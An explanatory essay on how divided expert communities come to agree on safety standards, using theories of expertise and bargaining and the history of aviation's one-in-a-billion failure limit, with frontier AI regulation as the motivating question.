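# How divided experts come to agree on one safety standard, and what this means for AI

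## What would it mean for experts to converge on one safety standard?

A safety standard is a requirement that a product or activity must meet because it could hurt people. Airliners, nuclear reactors and medicines must all meet such standards, and in each of those fields specialists who had long disagreed came at least partly to work to a common one. In other fields they never did. The question is still open for artificial intelligence, where researchers, companies and governments disagree about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. They disagree about how dangerous these models are, what would count as evidence either way, and what the law should require.

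The word "standard" causes some confusion because many standards are voluntary. In the trade-law sense, which the OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* adopts, a standard is a document from a recognised body that nobody has to follow. A regulatory standard is a requirement that a regulator applies in deciding whether a product or activity may go ahead. Regulators often base these requirements on voluntary standards. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the National Academies, which advise the US federal government on science, lists international standards for cars, medical devices and machinery that underpin many countries' binding rules.

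An expert community is a group of specialists who share training, methods and venues, and who judge each other's work. Machine-learning researchers, who have their own large conferences, are one such community. Safety engineers, who meet at conferences for particular industries, are another. The same National Academies committee found the two communities' norms and culture different enough that it asked for special "bridge" conferences between them. Expert communities are fragmented when they study one technology with different assumptions, methods or aims, and they converge when they move towards the same position.

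### Four things to agree on

Suppose a town owns an old suspension bridge and asks two groups of engineers whether lorries may cross it. One group trusts load tests, which involve parking heavy lorries on the deck and measuring how far it sags. The other trusts computer models of the cables. The two groups could agree or disagree about the facts of the hazard, the methods of producing evidence, the acceptable level of risk, and the legal rule.

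The testers and the modellers may agree that rust has eaten through a third of the wires in the main cable. They can still think each other's methods worthless, tolerate very different chances of a collapse, and want different rules, with the testers favouring a weight limit and the modellers closure. Or they might agree only on method. Both would take a load test as decisive, but until someone runs one, they disagree about the cable's condition, how much risk to accept and what the town should do this winter. Agreeing on an acceptable level of risk would also leave other questions open. Two engineers who would both accept one collapse in 100,000 years can disagree about whether this bridge meets that figure, how to find out, and whether the figure belongs in the law.

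The groups can also agree on a rule without sharing any of the reasons for it. Suppose the testers think the cable is weak but accept a fair amount of risk, while the modellers think it is sound but accept almost none. Both may support a ten-tonne limit. A regulator can act on that agreement, but it is fragile, because a new measurement showing that the cable is sound would lead the testers to ask for a higher limit and leave the modellers' position unchanged. So "the experts agree" is incomplete until someone specifies what they agree about, and agreement on the rule is weak evidence that they agree on the cable's strength or how much risk is acceptable.

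### What a rule can prescribe

A rule for the bridge could take several forms, and each requires a different kind of agreement. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a study on high-hazard industries, classifies binding rules by whether they mandate a means or an end, and by whether they target one contributing cause or the ultimate problem.

A design standard requires a particular means, such as a grade of steel or a type of valve. An inspector can check it easily, but it is only indirectly tied to the harm it is meant to prevent, and it leaves firms little room to adopt something better. An outcome standard requires a result, for instance that a bridge can carry forty tonnes without lasting damage. Firms can choose how to comply, though in some fields the outcome is hard or expensive to measure. The broadest outcome standards are general duties,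 such as keeping a workplace free of recognised hazards, which are mostly enforced after something has gone wrong.

A process standard requires the owner to manage the risk by analysing the hazards, then writing, carrying out, auditing and revising a plan. The National Academies consider this useful where outcomes are difficult to measure, but note that the regulator needs enough expertise to judge each firm's plan. A standard can also prescribe a kind of evidence, such as the results of a specified load test, which the owner must submit before the first lorry crosses. The academies' scheme has no separate category for this last type, but it deserves one here because two communities that cannot agree on what makes a bridge safe may still agree on which test results they want to see.

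In practice, these types of standard overlap. In a 1988 opinion quoted by the Mercatus Center, a policy research centre, an American court observed that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. Even so, the US government has tended to prefer performance standards. A presidential order, which The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* dates to the early 1990s, told agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warned against taking the advantages of such standards for granted and asked regulators to look first at how they would enforce each alternative.

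Of these types, a process standard probably needs the least agreement to begin with, since experts who dispute the size of a hazard can all accept that the owner ought to study it. An outcome standard with a number in it needs much more, because experts must agree on the number and on how to tell whether a product meets it.

### When the river is a border

If two countries share the bridge, they can approach a single standard in two ways. One is harmonisation, where they rewrite their rules to require the same thing. The other is mutual recognition, where one regulator accepts another's approval whether or not their rules are identical.

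Harmonisation replaces differing national rules with a common one, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, warns that governments give up some control, the common rule may suit local conditions badly, and regulators have less room to try something new. Practice can also differ under a common rule. European Union directives apply to every member state, but each state writes them into its own law and enforces them itself, and enforcement varies.

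An earlier review, the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation*, found governments moving away from complete harmonisation and towards more flexible arrangements such as mutual recognition. Under most mutual recognition agreements, countries accept each other's testing bodies, so that a laboratory in one country can certify a product against the other country's requirements. They rarely recognise each other's rules, and the main exceptions are the European Union and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. The OECD also reports that these agreements work only where the rules already differ little and the regulators trust each other. Mutual recognition therefore doesn't offer much of a way around expert disagreement, because it tends to work after much of the disagreement has gone.

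Experts can converge on test methods without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable or what the law should require. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, for example, countries accept each other's chemical test results but can still make different decisions about the same chemical. The OECD estimates that accepting each other's results saves more than 309 million euros a year.

### What the law does in the meantime

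Experts can take a long time to agree on whether the bridge is safe, and in the meantime it must be either open or shut. The default rule is what the law permits or forbids until they agree. In a town with a permissive default, lorries cross until somebody shows that the bridge is dangerous. In a town with a restrictive default, no lorry crosses until somebody shows that it is safe, even though the evidence and the disagreement are the same as in the first town.

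Regulators enforce a restrictive default through permits and licences, and a permissive one largely through penalties and liability after the event. The National Academies note that penalties may fail to deter a firm that doesn't believe an accident will happen or counts on bankruptcy to cap what it pays, and that they are hard to accept as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic. A later committee of the academies, writing about machine learning in safety-critical systems, wanted to shift the default from investigating after accidents to requiring manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an opinion piece, cites a still stricter approach in biosafety, where it says researchers handle a virus of unknown lethality in the most secure class of laboratory until they know more.

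A default also affects how hard people try to settle the argument, because whoever it favours can wait. A bridge owner has much more reason to pay for a load test when the bridge is shut than when it is open and collecting tolls.

### What a number claims, and how to check it

A restrictive default raises an awkward question: could anyone ever supply the proof? With numerical standards the answer is sometimes no.

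Civil aviation limits some critical equipment to one failure in a billion hours of operation. This limit is a rate, so it allows some failures. A fleet that ran for 50 million hours a year at exactly that rate would have one failure every twenty years on average. A failure rate makes sense even for software, which never wears out. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the faults are there from the start, but the inputs that trigger them arrive more or less at random, so the failures do too.

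How long must a system run without failing before an observer can believe the number? Suppose that each trial fails with the same probability p, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One trial passes without failure with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now suppose that n trials have in fact gone by with no failures. By convention, the observer rules out every value of p that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

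(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the "rule of three", if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a certain complication can rule out, with 95% confidence, a complication rate above about 3% (the exact bound is 2.95%), but she cannot rule out a rate of 2%.

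The rule also gives the number of failure-free trials needed to support a target failure probability p, which is n ≈ 3/p. A target of one failure in 10,000 demands on a protection system requires 30,000 demands without a failure. This is feasible for some systems and falls within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 that *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives. A target of one failure in a billion hours, treating each hour as a trial, requires 3 billion failure-free hours. A single unit would have to run continuously for about 340,000 years, and a thousand units side by side would need 340 years. For 99% confidence, the 3 must be replaced with 4.6, as Ladkin's 2015 tables in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* show, which raises the time for a single unit to about 525,000 years.

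Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take, on average, to produce its first failure in a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. That target is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. The test would take about 1.14 million years with one unit and still take 114 years with 10,000 units.

According to Ladkin, all this assumes that the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in later use, that past running does not affect the chance of the next failure, and that the testers notice every failure. He gives an example of how easily a hidden condition gets in. A developer assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. No number of failure-free hours with GPS available would have revealed this dependence. *Demonstrating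 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a long run of successes may come from tests that resemble one another, or from a faulty checking program that passes wrong answers. Faster computers now let engineers simulate a great deal of operation, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then whether engineers can trust the simulation and the checking program.

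Taken literally, a rule to "prove one in a billion before you start" would keep any system from entering service. One solution is to ask for less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that an aircraft regulator needs confidence only for about the first six months and the few aircraft then in service, and that failure-free experience from those months supports the next six months with a larger fleet. This is sensible, but confidence in the first flights still depends on engineers' judgement of how well the makers built and checked the system, rather than on counted hours.

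Experts disagree about that judgement even when they accept all the arithmetic. Reviewing twenty years of debate over software in critical systems, Littlewood and Strigini described practitioners they respected who rejected failure probabilities for design faults altogether and wanted better engineering practices instead. Others drew the opposite lesson from the same limit on testing, arguing that because nobody could demonstrate the figure, it had been right all along to certify systems without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini wanted to keep the probabilities and state openly how much confidence each claim deserved. They thought society could loosen a requirement that couldn't be proved, but that this would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by stretching the technical evidence.

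When counting can't settle whether a system is safe, somebody has to argue from the remaining evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a frontier model, much of the evidence would come from evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Ladkin's condition about inputs applies to these tests too, so they have to resemble what the model will meet in use.

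## What do theories of expertise and standard-setting predict?

When tests cannot settle whether a technology is safe, a government has to rely on somebody's judgement. Political scientists disagree about whose judgement ends up in the standard. Some think it is that of experts who agree among themselves and reach officials at the right moment. Others think the states and firms with the most bargaining power choose the standard, and experts fill in the details. Legal scholars have described how people can also agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right.

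### Experts and uncertain governments

Peter Haas made the best-known argument for the influence of experts. *Introduction* (Haas 1992), the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, describes "epistemic communities", networks of recognised professionals with an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members of such a network share values, which give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces a problem and which policies would relieve it. They apply the same tests of validity when deciding which claims to accept. They also have a common policy enterprise, meaning that they direct their work at a particular set of problems because they think people will be better off for it.

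In Haas's scheme, members of a profession share methods but need not share values or a policy aim. Economists as a whole are a profession, while the Keynesians among them could be an epistemic community. Interest groups share values and aims, but they don't depend on a shared understanding of causes. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, but he did not expect this of interest groups.

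Experts gain influence when politicians face technical questions they cannot answer themselves. Politicians are used to guessing at a rival's intentions, but they cannot work out what a gas does to the ozone layer. Often they don't realise how little they understand until a crisis, a failed policy or sometimes the experts' own findings force them to look for help. According to Haas, uncertainty also weakens ordinary power politics for a while, because leaders who don't understand a problem cannot easily tell who their allies will be or which strategy will keep them in office.

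The specialists then explain what causes the problem and what is likely to follow from each course of action, which may change what a government believes its own interests to be. They also rule out some options, though officials still choose among the rest. Finally, some of the specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, so that their understanding of the problem outlasts the crisis. If members of the same network advise several governments, those governments' policies should start to look alike.

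Haas was explaining how experts influence policy, and he said that an epistemic community's consensus is not necessarily true. A standard could therefore spread in the way he described and still be a bad standard. He also noted that expert agreement does not always produce a common policy. In international commodity trade, the new consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and attempts to coordinate policy collapsed. He pointed to other cases, including the regulation of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin in the United States and Britain, in which governments reacted differently to the same agreed evidence.

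### The Mediterranean, the ozone layer and missile defence

Haas first developed the argument from a study of sea pollution. In 1975 the countries around the Mediterranean, several of them hostile to one another, adopted a joint plan to clean it up. In *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), Haas argued that the plan gave ecologists and marine scientists a stronger position inside their own governments, which they used to align national policies and press for broader and stricter rules. Other natural scientists joined them without sharing all their values. The case is better evidence of how a standard tightens and spreads than of how one begins, because the governments created the plan before it strengthened the scientists' position.

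His second case was the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. When evidence emerged that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, in the same 1992 issue, credits them with influencing both the timing and the strictness of the controls. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to taking control of the channels through which governments made decisions. He also reported that atmospheric scientists employed by industry stood by their findings against their company's immediate economic interests, as one would expect of people bound by shared tests of validity.

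Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, read the same events differently from Haas. He argued that ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution, which made the companies able to supply one central to the outcome. He accepted that regulation pushed firms to innovate but thought this was only part of what happened. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, a year after the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and when the company also had possible substitutes in view. The Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, followed in 1987. Both accounts fit this sequence, although only Haas's explains why anyone suspected the chemicals in the first place.

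The political scientist Emanuel Adler applied the argument to military policy, where one might expect experts to matter least. American strategists and scientists came to think that a country with a system for shooting down incoming missiles might feel protected enough to strike first, and that its opponent would build more missiles to get through. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) gave an American epistemic community a key role in creating the shared understanding behind this kind of arms control. He also found that the community was made up of several factions with common ground against various rivals, so a group may need less internal agreement than Haas's four conditions suggest. The case also gives sceptics some support, because these experts lived in one of the two countries whose consent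 mattered.

### Were the experts really responsible?

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, collected the objections raised since Haas wrote. Several critics suspected that experts win only when they have powerful allies. David Toke and Ronald Krebs thought researchers too readily assumed that experts have access to decision-makers. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argued that experts must join political coalitions to have influence, and then bargain like everyone else. The ozone case can be read this way. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members Haas identified, includes chemists and physicists, but also Richard Benedick, a senior State Department official who became the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol. Members like him worked inside the government and hardly needed to persuade it from outside.

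Haas conceded much of this. John Ikenberry's study in Haas's own issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, indicated that specialists' agreement had influence only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. Haas accepted that the distribution of power strongly conditions how far states follow expert advice. He replied that power doesn't explain a policy's content. A strong state can insist on some limit for a chemical, but its strength doesn't determine which limit it chooses. He added that when politicians call in experts to justify a decision they have already made, the experts may steer the policy in a different direction.

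Another worry is that researchers infer a community's cohesion from its success. Cross's main hypothesis is that cohesive communities have more influence than divided ones. But anyone who starts from a famous treaty and interviews the people behind it is likely to find a group that seems to have agreed all along, because the disagreements have faded and the people who lost them have left. Most research on epistemic communities consists of single case studies, which makes this mistake easy. To guard against it, researchers can measure agreement before the outcome is known. Haas proposed identifying members' beliefs from their early publications and testimony, including whether their models used the same key variables and equations, and then comparing countries where the community was active with countries where it wasn't. Cross also wanted more comparison, and treated cohesion as a matter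 of degree. These precautions would let evidence count against the hypothesis, which is impossible if the treaty itself is taken as proof of cohesion.

Rival communities may also prevent each other from having influence. Haas acknowledged that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, officials tend to decide on political grounds. Cross likewise expected conflicting evidence from several communities to make it harder for any one of them to succeed. But neither thought rivalry made influence impossible, and one finding Cross reviewed was that a network does better when its competitors are less cohesive or less certain of their aims. Adler's factions prevailed despite having rivals. Still, Haas's mechanism is least useful in the hardest case for this question, communities that start out divided, because it explains how a consensus becomes law much better than how experts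 reach one.

Cross's review also reports that researchers have found experts more persuasive when officials are unhappy with existing policy, when respected numerical data are available, and when the question concerns natural systems rather than social ones. They have also found experts more persuasive when they shape the terms of a debate early on than when they try to sway the final decision. These conditions are useful because a historian can check most of them without first knowing whether the experts succeeded.

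### Bargaining over whose standard

In Haas's account, governments often don't know what they want until experts help them work it out. Stephen Krasner considered what happens when they do know and want different things. In *Global Communications and National Power*, a 1991 article on broadcasting, telecommunications and satellites, he found that states mostly disagreed about which of several good deals to choose, rather than missing out on a deal that would have helped everyone. They were on what economists call the Pareto frontier. Better knowledge can help states reach this frontier, but once they are on it, none can gain without another losing.

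In a simple example, two countries, North and South, each choose between safety standards A and B for the same product. North's factories already use something close to A, and South's use something close to B. If both countries adopt A, North gets a payoff of 3 and South gets 2. If both adopt B, the payoffs are reversed. If they adopt different standards, each gets m.

| | South adopts A | South adopts B |
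|---|---|---|
| **North adopts A** | North 3, South 2 | m each |
| **North adopts B** | m each | North 2, South 3 |

Suppose m is 1. If South is convinced that North will stick with A, South can get 2 by accepting A or 1 by refusing, so it accepts. Likewise, North would accept B if it were convinced that South would stick with B. Both countries prefer either common standard to having two, and either is stable once both have adopted it. They may still spend years in a stand-off, each hoping the other will give in.

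If m rises to 2.2, South would rather keep its own standard and get 2.2 than accept A and get 2. North would likewise rather keep its own standard than accept B. Each country does better with its own standard whatever the other does, so they end up with two standards. South accepts A without compensation only if m is below 2, and more expert agreement on the safety of A makes no difference unless it changes one of the payoffs.

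A side payment can sometimes make agreement possible. With m at 2.2, North gains 0.8 if both countries use A, while South loses 0.2. North could pay South anything between 0.2 and 0.8, perhaps by funding new equipment, and both would be better off. The two payoffs under a common standard always add up to 5, so this works only while m is below 2.5. Above that, the countries' combined payoff is higher with two standards.

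m can also differ between North and South. If separate standards would give North 2.5 and South only 1, North can credibly refuse B but South cannot credibly refuse A, so the common standard will be A. North's bargaining power here comes from being able to accept separate standards.

The value of m therefore depends mostly on how much a side loses by going without a common standard. Trade lowers m, because manufacturers who sell in both countries must build and test everything twice. Physical interdependence lowers it further, because airliners land in other countries and two radio stations on one frequency interfere with each other. A large home market raises m, because firms can prosper without exporting. Easy conversion between standards also raises it, as does mutual recognition, which makes it easier to keep different rules. An accident lowers m only if it makes separate standards look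 more dangerous or more expensive. A disaster that both countries blame on a careless operator might not change it. Where the two sides are expert communities or firms within one country, m depends on the default rule and is higher for the side the default favours.

Krasner's cases fit this pattern fairly well. In radio spectrum and telecommunications, no state could settle the distributional questions alone, and Krasner found that states created common rules, which changed as national power shifted. In remote sensing, which means observing the earth from satellites, power was lopsided, and a state with its own satellites could go ahead without other states' consent. States didn't agree on basic principles, and no common regime formed.

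Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe studied the bodies where much of this bargaining takes place, such as the International Organization for Standardization. In a 2003 article they argued that European firms had an advantage there. European countries typically have a single national standards body, through which firms hear about proposals early and can present a common position. American standard-setting is split among hundreds of competing organisations, so American firms often heard about a draft too late to change it and then had to pay to adapt. Mattli and Büthe later found the reverse in accounting, where the United States had one strong standard-setter and Europe was divided. Market size alone would not have predicted this pattern, which means that good organisation at home can partly make up for a smaller market.

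In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner argued that effective global standards depend on agreement among the great powers, which he defined as governments with large internal markets, above all the United States and the European Union. When those two agree, other countries tend to follow because they need to sell there. When they disagree, either each gathers its own followers and rival standards persist, or governments all sign a global standard that none of them enforces. Counting treaties can therefore overstate how far standards have converged.

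### Agreement without shared reasons

All of these accounts assume that somebody's view wins, by persuasion or by pressure. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in the 1990s that a group can often reach a decision without resolving its deeper disagreement. He called the result an incompletely theorised agreement. People may support a law protecting an endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature, because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might one day yield a medicine. They can vote for the law without agreeing on which reason is best. The testers and modellers who both wanted a ten-tonne limit on the bridge had made this kind of agreement.

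Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas have proposed the same approach for AI policy. They were concerned about a loose division between researchers who work on harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and researchers who worry about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas thought the two groups could support some of the same policies. For example, restraint in publishing research that is easy to misuse appeals both to people worried about criminals today and to people worried about the open development of advanced systems later. They saw similar overlaps in military AI, disinformation and technologies that manipulate what people see. They argued that the two groups would have more influence with policymakers if they worked together than if they competed for attention.

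They recommended it only where a disagreement is hard to resolve and action is urgent, and they acknowledged its weaknesses. Because nobody has worked out how far the agreement extends, it may break down without warning when a new question comes up. Agreeing too early can also end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome was agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI", which hides the dispute and gives a regulator nothing to enforce. To avoid this, they wanted such agreements tied to concrete policies.

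The theory of incompletely theorised agreement holds that people can accept a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. This is a modest claim, and almost any compromise can be described this way afterwards. The theory is more informative when the participants wrote down their reasons at the time. If they agreed on the reasons before they agreed on the rule, the theory does not apply and some other explanation is needed.

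### What to look for in the cases

A crash or a poisoning can lead officials to seek advice, as Haas expected, but it can also make the drawbacks of separate standards too great to accept, as in the bargaining example. An accident shortly before a new standard therefore doesn't favour either explanation. Telling them apart requires evidence of who moved first, whose rule survived, and what reasons people gave.

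| Account | What one should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Haas: expert networks | Experts share causal beliefs and tests of validity before officials act; they gain advisory or regulatory posts; the rule follows their earlier publications | Countries adopt the same rule whether or not these experts had any access |
| Krasner: bargaining | The common rule resembles that of the side best able to live with disagreement, and changes when power shifts | A strong state gives up its preferred rule after new evidence, with its costs and markets unchanged |
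| Mattli and Büthe: control of standards bodies | Those with unified national bodies and early access to drafts get more of what they want | Well-organised latecomers do as well as those present from the start |
| Drezner: great-power agreement | The largest markets agree first and others follow; without their agreement, rival or unenforced standards remain | An enforced global standard takes hold while the largest markets still disagree |
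| Sunstein: incompletely theorised agreement | Supporters give different reasons for one concrete rule, and go on disagreeing after adopting it | Their reasons converge before they agree on the rule |

More than one of these theories can be true of the same standard. For example, experts might decide which tests a medicine must pass, while the country with the largest market decides whose version of the paperwork everyone else must fill in.

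## How did aviation regulators arrive at one numerical safety standard?

Before an airliner can enter service in the United States or Europe, its manufacturer must persuade the regulator there that no system failure is likely to destroy the aircraft. Both regulators interpret this as limiting the probability of each such failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s, but the two regulators' rules for applying it did not match closely until 2024.

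The American rule applies to "catastrophic failure conditions". A failure condition is a state of the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud, that several different breakdowns may cause. It is catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually by destroying the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, revised the rule in August 2024. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure.

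The rule defines "extremely improbable" in words, as something nobody expects to happen in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA guidance document without the force of law, puts the average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. A calculated result up to three times higher may still pass, and a manufacturer may propose another way of showing compliance. Less severe failure conditions have looser limits.

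| Severity | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

### Where one in a billion came from

According to the FAA, British regulators worked out the limit for Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that failures in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard to check this total proved onerous, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and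 gave each an equal share:

(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000,000

(1 in 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

*Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) gives a different starting point of roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. The same tenth of that rate is four per 10 million hours, and Vincent explained the target of one per 10 million as a deliberate improvement on the record. In the FAA's version, the regulators held Concorde to the existing rate. The two versions reach the same target from accident rates that differ by a factor of four, so the accident record alone can't have determined the target.

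Only the starting accident rate was measured. The one-tenth share attributed to aircraft systems is a rough estimate, and the target is a decision about acceptable risk. The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions is an assumption, and dividing the target equally among them is a convenience, since a regulator could have allowed more risk for a condition that was hard to prevent and less for the others. The total risk depends heavily on the number of conditions. If an aircraft had 1,000, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, the rate the British regulators had started from for all causes.

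Even with 100 conditions, the limit is less strict than it sounds. Suppose all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours before they retire. At one in a billion per hour, any particular condition is expected to occur 0.1 times, so it will probably never happen. But a designer who exactly meets the limit for each of 100 such conditions should still expect about ten disasters.

The FAA warns that the values are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft in service have been acceptably safe. That record supports the whole method, which includes backup systems and engineers' judgement as well as the numbers, so it doesn't show that one in a billion was the right figure.

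### How manufacturers argue for a figure they cannot test

Because of the rule of three, manufacturers cannot feasibly test for a one-in-a-billion probability directly, so they argue from smaller failures that they can count. Engineers list what each system does, ask what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing, and classify the result by severity. The severity determines how unlikely the result has to be. For a catastrophic condition, they work backwards through a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also work forwards from each component's possible failures to their effects on the aircraft.

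Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers and needs only one. Each fails about once in 100,000 hours, which is often enough to measure. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the limit. But if one in a thousand failures of the first computer also disables the second, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 100 million, which is ten times the limit.

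The argument therefore depends heavily on systems failing independently. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for equipment installed so close together that one fault could damage both systems, outside events such as a bird strike or burst tyre, and shared mistakes in design or maintenance. It also requires them to assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely, and to show that the aircraft would survive. The FAA accidentally dropped this single-failure requirement from the general rule in 1970, but manufacturers kept following it, and the agency restored the wording in 2024.

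For some hazards, the FAA no longer relies on probabilities. Manufacturers generally couldn't show that a jammed flight control was extremely improbable, so they must now assume that a jam will happen and show that the aircraft can still land. (The rule exempts jams just before touchdown, for which no practical demonstration exists.) For complex electronics and software, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, so it relies on planned checks of the requirements, design and finished product. These checks must be more rigorous where a failure would do more harm.

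The agency doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake either. Its guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if the warning is recognisable and responding doesn't overload the crew.

Engineers' judgement has always taken precedence over calculations. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), which first attached numbers to the agency's rule, presented the calculations as a supplement to the judgement of the agency's own pilots and engineers. Under the current guidance, a calculated result below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

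### Agreement on the number, disagreement on hidden failures

Before the 1950s, most aircraft systems were simple and self-contained, so a failure in one rarely affected another. Vincent credits automatic landing systems, which arrived in the early 1960s, with making numerical analysis central. These systems had so many connections that nobody could tell by inspection whether they were safe. In 1970 the FAA began requiring manufacturers to consider combinations of faults and to relate their probability to their consequences. It didn't define "extremely improbable" numerically until 1982, when it adopted the substance of the British guidance. Later in the 1980s it aligned its rule and guidance with those of the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European national regulators. The main remaining difference was a "hazardous" category that only the Europeans had.

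By the end of the 1980s, the two sides agreed on the method and on the limit for catastrophes. They had not settled what to do about latent failures, which go unnoticed when they occur. The FAA gives the example of a Lauda Air airliner that crashed in Thailand after a thrust reverser deployed in flight. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on landing. A latent failure had left the aircraft one more failure away from disaster. The FAA's remedy was a third lock on the reverser.

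An average can hide this danger. Suppose one aircraft in a million is flying with a broken lock at any given time, and its remaining lock fails once in 1,000 hours. The average risk across the fleet is 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion per hour, which meets the limit. But anyone aboard the aircraft with the broken lock faces a one in 1,000 chance of disaster every hour. Engineers had to decide whether the law should limit the risk on that aircraft as well as the average.

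At a conference in Toronto in June 1992, the FAA announced that it would move its work on harmonising the two sets of rules to its existing rulemaking advisory committee. Over the next six years the committee assigned work on engines, structural loads, system design and flight controls to four working groups. All four considered latent failures, but their recommendations were inconsistent. Newer aircraft combined systems that had once been separate, so manufacturers were unsure which criteria applied. The FAA and its European, Canadian and Brazilian counterparts decided they needed common criteria. In 2006 the FAA asked for a new group to write them, and in May 2010 the group recommended one set for all systems.

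Under the rule that followed, manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical. If one latent failure and one further failure could together destroy the aircraft, and the manufacturer can't design the combination out, two limits apply. The probability that the latent failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the probability of the further failure no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The remaining lock in the example would fail 100 times more often than the second limit allows.

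The limit on latent failures also determines how often mechanics must look for them. If a lock breaks once in a million hours on average, inspecting it every 1,000 hours keeps the probability that it is broken at or below 1 in 1,000. The one in a billion average still applies, so if a latent failure is at the 1 in 1,000 limit, the further failure can be no more likely than one in a million per hour.

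### Why the law took so long

The European Union's new aviation regulator, EASA, included the system-design group's recommendations in its first rules for large airliners in October 2003. EASA adopted the common criteria for latent failures in January 2020. The FAA proposed its own version in December 2022 and issued the final rule in August 2024, 32 years after Toronto and 14 years after the engineers' report.

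Disagreement among the working groups helps explain the delay up to 2010. The best clue to the delay over the next 14 years is the FAA's cost analysis. Most of the requirements were already in effect through industry practice, findings that a design was equally safe, or special conditions, which are requirements the agency writes for an aircraft with unusual features. Some special conditions had been in use for 20 to 40 years. American manufacturers also had to meet the European rules to sell in Europe. Putting the requirements into American law would therefore change little in their factories, so doing so was probably less urgent.

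Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, argued that the FAA should measure the cost of the change against the existing American rule. The FAA replied that the right comparison was the European rule, since manufacturers already had to comply with it, and concluded that the extra cost was minimal. Because Europe had acted first, the FAA could more easily justify the same rule.

The delay still meant that, until 2024, American rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft that could be destroyed by one latent failure combined with one other failure. Inspections for significant latent failures were industry practice, not a legal requirement.

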